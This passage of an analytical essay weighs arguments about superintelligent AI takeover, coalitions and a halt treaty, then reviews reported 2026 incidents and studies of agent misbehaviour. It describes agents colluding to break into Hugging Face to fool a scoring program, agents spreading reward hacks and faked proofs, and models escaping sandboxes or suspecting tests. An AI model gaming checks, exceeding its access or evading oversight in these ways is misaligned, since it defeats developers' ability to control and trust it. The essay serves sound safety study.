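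The AIs wouldn't have to reveal themselves, though. Each could send a short, readable program to negotiate for it. They would then need assurance that the others would honour the result, perhaps from robots they had built together to enforce it. A programming contest in 2015 showed how such a project could go wrong. Entrants wrote software that looked honest but would cheat in an imaginary nuclear inspection. The winning program covertly changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then have got credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

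Growth makes promises harder to trust as well. Suppose two systems are equally big today, but one doubles every year and the other every two years. After four years the first is four times as big as the second. If each system's chance of winning a war is proportional to its size, the first system's chance has risen from 50 to 80 per cent, and it has reason to demand a better deal. The second can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight now.

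Still, Hotz asks for more than cooperation requires. The fishers of Alanya cooperated without reading one another's minds, since they could see who was in which spot and would all be back the next day. AIs that share a star could similarly watch one another's collectors and respond to cheating. They might still fail to cooperate, but the prisoner's dilemma doesn't show that failure is inevitable.

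Whether AIs would fight or cooperate may not matter much for people. A fight would probably start on Earth, where the AIs' factories are, and AIs that cooperated would have no need to include people. Yudkowsky has given the example of 20 superintelligences that cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because people can't check a superintelligence's code well enough to take part. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a coalition that had already divided the available resources would not want to divide them again with newcomers.

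That is a better argument against admitting another superintelligence than against sparing people. If 20 members had equal shares and admitted a twenty-first on the same terms, each would lose almost 5 per cent of what it had. They would give up about a hundred million times less by leaving Earth its sunlight. But people could build the twenty-first member, so the coalition would have a strong reason to take away that ability, and killing them would be one way to do it.

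If a coalition used up the sunlight, it would also be for a different reason: its members would have decided together how to use it all, rather than each taking more to keep up with a rival. By Assadi's definition this could even count as a chosen future, because the definition depends on what the most powerful parties want. A coalition would be safer for people than a race in one respect. A system that delays its expansion by a month to protect people could lose a race, whereas the members of a coalition could all agree to wait, though they would do so only if at least one of them cared enough to ask.

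### A treaty before the race

Yudkowsky's remedy, still only a proposal in late 2026, is an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. It would apply before any such system existed, while the parties were still governments whose citizens need Earth. If Yudkowsky is right, a country that built a superintelligence would kill its own people along with everyone else's, so every government would gain from a halt. But a government that thought it could control its superintelligence would expect to gain a lot by breaking the treaty, so the treaty's success depends largely on whether governments believe him.

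Such a treaty would meet some of Ostrom's conditions. Large data centres use a great deal of electricity and need specialised chips, so they would be hard to hide from other countries' intelligence services. But better methods can reduce the number of chips needed. If that number halved every year, a limit set at a thousandth of what a superintelligence would need today would stop working in ten years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, while companies could keep their improvements secret.

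The treaty might also have to last a long time. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a pause of a few years to be enough to make superintelligence safe, and has put more hope in making people more intelligent. If a treaty had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 55 per cent chance of lasting 30 years.

The main political objection is that anyone powerful enough to enforce the halt everywhere would be dangerous. In the debate, Yudkowsky confirmed that he wanted international control over AI chips, and he and Hotz agreed that a central body with that power sounded terrifying. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a worldwide tyranny could last longer than earlier ones because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival.

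A treaty on one technology is much more limited than a world government, and countries could enforce it on each other through inspections and sanctions without creating a single authority. Assadi thinks this kind of coordination may be more promising than world government for that reason. But Yudkowsky insists that the halt must hold in every country, including those that never sign, and inspections and sanctions might not stop a determined country. Governments would be willing to use more force if they took the danger more seriously.

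## What AI systems have done so far: persistence, rivalry and shared resources

How much force governments would accept depends on how dangerous they think AI is, and what AI systems have already done is part of the evidence. Nobody can test Yudkowsky's whole argument, because no existing system could enclose the Sun. But researchers can test parts of it, such as whether AI agents keep going when a task looks impossible and whether groups of them drift towards results nobody asked for.

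### Tasks that couldn't be done as intended

Yudkowsky's example of an AI going hard came from a security test that OpenAI ran in 2024 on o1-preview, an early version of o1. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in MIRI's copy of his essay, the model searched its surroundings, found a mistake in how the test equipment was set up and briefly tried to repair the program. When that didn't work, it used the same mistake to start a new copy of the program that output the text.

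This was a single attempt, and OpenAI noted that its test system remained secure. The attempt shows that a model can persist after the intended solution has become impossible. It is weaker evidence about resources, because OpenAI doesn't describe the model using its new access for anything except getting the text.

A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on tasks that each involved breaking into a program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs couldn't be broken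 into that way.

One agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. About 1,200 eventually took part, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed OpenAI's scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal solutions. The program didn't read transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

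The agents were in much the same position as the AI that could never be sure its car was red. Passing one task is a limited goal, but the agents weren't sure they would pass, so they kept working for days and got into another company's computers. A limited goal gives little protection if the agent can't tell when it has achieved it.

The attack also gives some support to the claim that one persistent system can be enough, since one agent's request for help brought in hundreds of others. It is less clear that commercial pressure produced such agents. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which the investigators describe as highly persistent and which OpenAI said it had never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, running without some of its usual safeguards.

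Some of the agents' behaviour went beyond simple self-preservation. Several ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little computing budget left, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of this.

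Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Since that model had taken part in the attack, they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, still called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

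### Copying a cheat

At the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board quickly joined in. Contagion is one possible explanation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests another, that the agents that found the board may have been unusually willing to join, because agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for a way to cheat.

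An experiment can avoid this problem by controlling which agents see a cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code for problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could honestly report the fault or submit correct code anyway. It cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

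Copies of GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had passed, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated.

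Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent of agents to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. No agent planned this or gave orders to the others.

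Some agents cheated without an example to copy. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent did so after seeing six honest teammates fail. Telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests also made cheating much more common. With that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and weren't given the sentence.

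Other results show that cheating doesn't always spread. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. So a capable model can keep looking for a solution without cheating, at least on these problems. But this may not hold for all Anthropic models. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

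Warnings from honest agents also worked well in some conditions. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Warnings were less effective when there were signs of approval. If the cheat had already been accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.

How long the habit lasts also matters, because a trait can build up through selection only if it persists. On a new problem in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70 per cent among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on their second problem. The models did not change during these experiments, so the cheating spread by imitation. For selection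 to occur, a developer would have to do something like train the next model on the work that had passed.

Google DeepMind saw a similar pattern when it set 100 agents to work on mathematical proofs and told them not to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found a way to make unproven statements pass the checking program. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fake proofs and copied them. In one run, the agents had solved 37 problems legitimately, and the trick then helped them clear the other 34 in 27 minutes.

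About 24 per cent of the agents tried to stop this, according to the technology site tbreak. They checked suspicious proofs, warned others, filed complaints and proposed better tests. By these figures the objectors outnumbered the cheats, but they had no way to enforce anything. A fake proof also needed to pass only once to close a problem, so most agents' restraint couldn't keep the problems open.

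To judge whether habits like these will become common in future models, researchers need to know how strongly training rewards them. Yudkowsky asked a similar question when he used Price's equation to work out how much companies could evolve. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Researchers at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several training set-ups. Such measurements could eventually replace some of the guesswork about what training selects for.

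### Winning audiences and sharing a lake

The cheating agents were mostly trying to pass a test, and few had rivals. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when language models compete for an audience's approval. They had models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, had simulated audiences choose between them, and then trained the models to produce more of what the audiences preferred.

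The training improved the models' results but also made them less honest, even though they had instructions to stay truthful. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing. In the elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation.

El and Zou rewarded success rather than lying, but some of the messages that succeeded were dishonest. Businesses could get the same result by keeping whichever model sold most. However, the audiences were language models, and real customers might notice more of the deception or punish it later. The percentages are also relative, so a large percentage rise in disinformation could start from a small amount. The study supports the claim that competition can select for behaviour nobody wants, but the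 models competed for approval and had no way to accumulate resources.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that comes closer to the commons model. In one version, five language-model agents share a lake that starts with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and can then discuss it. The remaining stock doubles, up to a limit of 100 tonnes.

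If the agents catch 50 tonnes between them, the other 50 double and the lake is full again. Each agent can therefore take 10 tonnes a month, or 120 tonnes in a year. If they each take 20 in the first month, the lake is empty and they get nothing more. But if one agent takes 20 while the others take 10, it gets an extra 10 tonnes immediately, and all of them share the loss when next month's stock falls to 80.

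Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on similar problems involving a pasture and pollution. All but the most powerful models failed to manage the resource sustainably, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54 per cent of its runs. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse, as did prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

These results are now old, and the failures may have had more to do with poor reasoning than with greed. An agent that doesn't work out how fast the fish recover can empty the lake by accident. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated key GovSim experiments and found that large models could cooperate with or without the extra prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. When they mixed models in one group, the better-performing ones could influence the others to behave more sustainably.

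More capable agents might avoid overuse that harms them. But all the agents in GovSim depend on the fish, so it doesn't test whether they would leave any for someone outside the group.

### Training against overreach

The incidents of summer 2026 also gave developers a reason to look for similar behaviour in their own models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic reported that it had raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and said that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

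In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model was better at finding security flaws but less likely to leave its sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. Anthropic had weakened the sandbox to see what the models would do. According to figures Help Net Security published that month, Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

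This is some of the best evidence that useful persistence and overreach don't have to increase together. Anthropic made the model more capable in one of the areas where overreach is most dangerous, and still reduced overreach by more than 90%. It also had commercial reasons to reduce it, because customers don't want a model that uses their passwords without permission.

A rate of 3.1 per cent is too high if one escape is enough to cause harm. In 50 independent scenarios, the chance of at least one escape would be about 79 per cent. Ordinary use would presumably produce fewer escapes, since Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt the model. Copies of one model may also fail together rather than independently.

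Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December that, in one of its alignment tests, an early version had considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases. A model that suspects a test might behave well only for that reason, or it might have behaved just as well anyway. The improvement is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether trained restraint is as shallow as Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

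### Bad plans and good skills

A system can also seek power without working out that power would help. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) argues that training could leave a model with a habit of seeking power, either because similar actions earned rewards or because the model has adopted a character that behaves that way. The same model might be very good at narrow tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, but bad at judging whether an action serves a wider plan. It could then successfully carry out dangerous steps in a plan that has no realistic chance of working.

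Taylor thinks this danger could arrive before the risk from AI systems that seek power rationally, because a rational system would wait until it had a reasonable chance of success. He recommends paying more attention to limiting a model's options, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on its motives. This would help against both kinds of system.

The Hugging Face attack fits part of this description. The agents were skilled enough to get deep into a company's computers, but they did it to learn about a check that didn't exist. One agent, which had organised much of the group's earlier work on fooling the scoring program, sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face and the target programs, although it recognised that there probably wasn't one. Still, the agents discussed at length how the attack might serve their purpose. They seem to have chosen it as a means to an end, based on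 false beliefs, rather than seeking power out of habit.

Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, is sceptical of the concept and criticises its use in discussions of the attack. Arepo argues that the concept is defined too unclearly to support real predictions, and that on the best available reading it predicts AI behaviour poorly. The agents' willingness to sacrifice their own runs illustrates the problem. Someone who already knows that the agents wanted to help the group can call both the sacrifices and the theft of login details instrumental. Predicting beforehand which agents would protect themselves would have been much more impressive.

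Which explanation is right matters for resource capture. A model with a crude habit of acquiring access might do a lot of damage, but it would have difficulty running the long industrial expansion needed to capture the Sun's output. Selection could still spread the habit if it brought some advantage, as in the example of systems that leave 10 per cent more copies. If the habit mostly led to failed plans, developers would have the opportunity and a reason to remove it.

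### Persistence, imitation and growth

The evidence for persistence is now fairly strong, but it comes partly from tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so it may overstate how often agents look for forbidden routes in ordinary work. The evidence that agents copy one another is stronger because Vaid controlled what the agents saw, although the copied behaviour often disappeared when the conversation or the problem changed.

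Neither kind of evidence shows that agents seek ever more resources. To show that, a system would have to keep acquiring them after they had stopped helping with its task. The o1 test ended when the model had the text. In GovSim, the lake limited how much anyone could take. The models in *SimulCost* that kept searching after finding an adequate answer come closer, but they wasted computation they already had and didn't try to get more.

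The Hugging Face agents acquired things they hadn't been given, including login details and access to other companies' computers. But the agent that had hoped for a link to the target programs seems to have lost interest when the others found none. The group's growth also depended on OpenAI. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the main board, and after six hours only 76 had. Many more arrived after OpenAI launched further batches. In the doubling model, by contrast, the growing operator makes its own copies.

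We don't know whether the agents would have stopped once they were confident of passing. Many of them, including the attack's most important coordinators, shut down at the same moment on 12 July, probably because of an outside process. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. A more informative experiment would give agents a task they could finish, let them verify that they had finished it, and leave extra computing power within reach.
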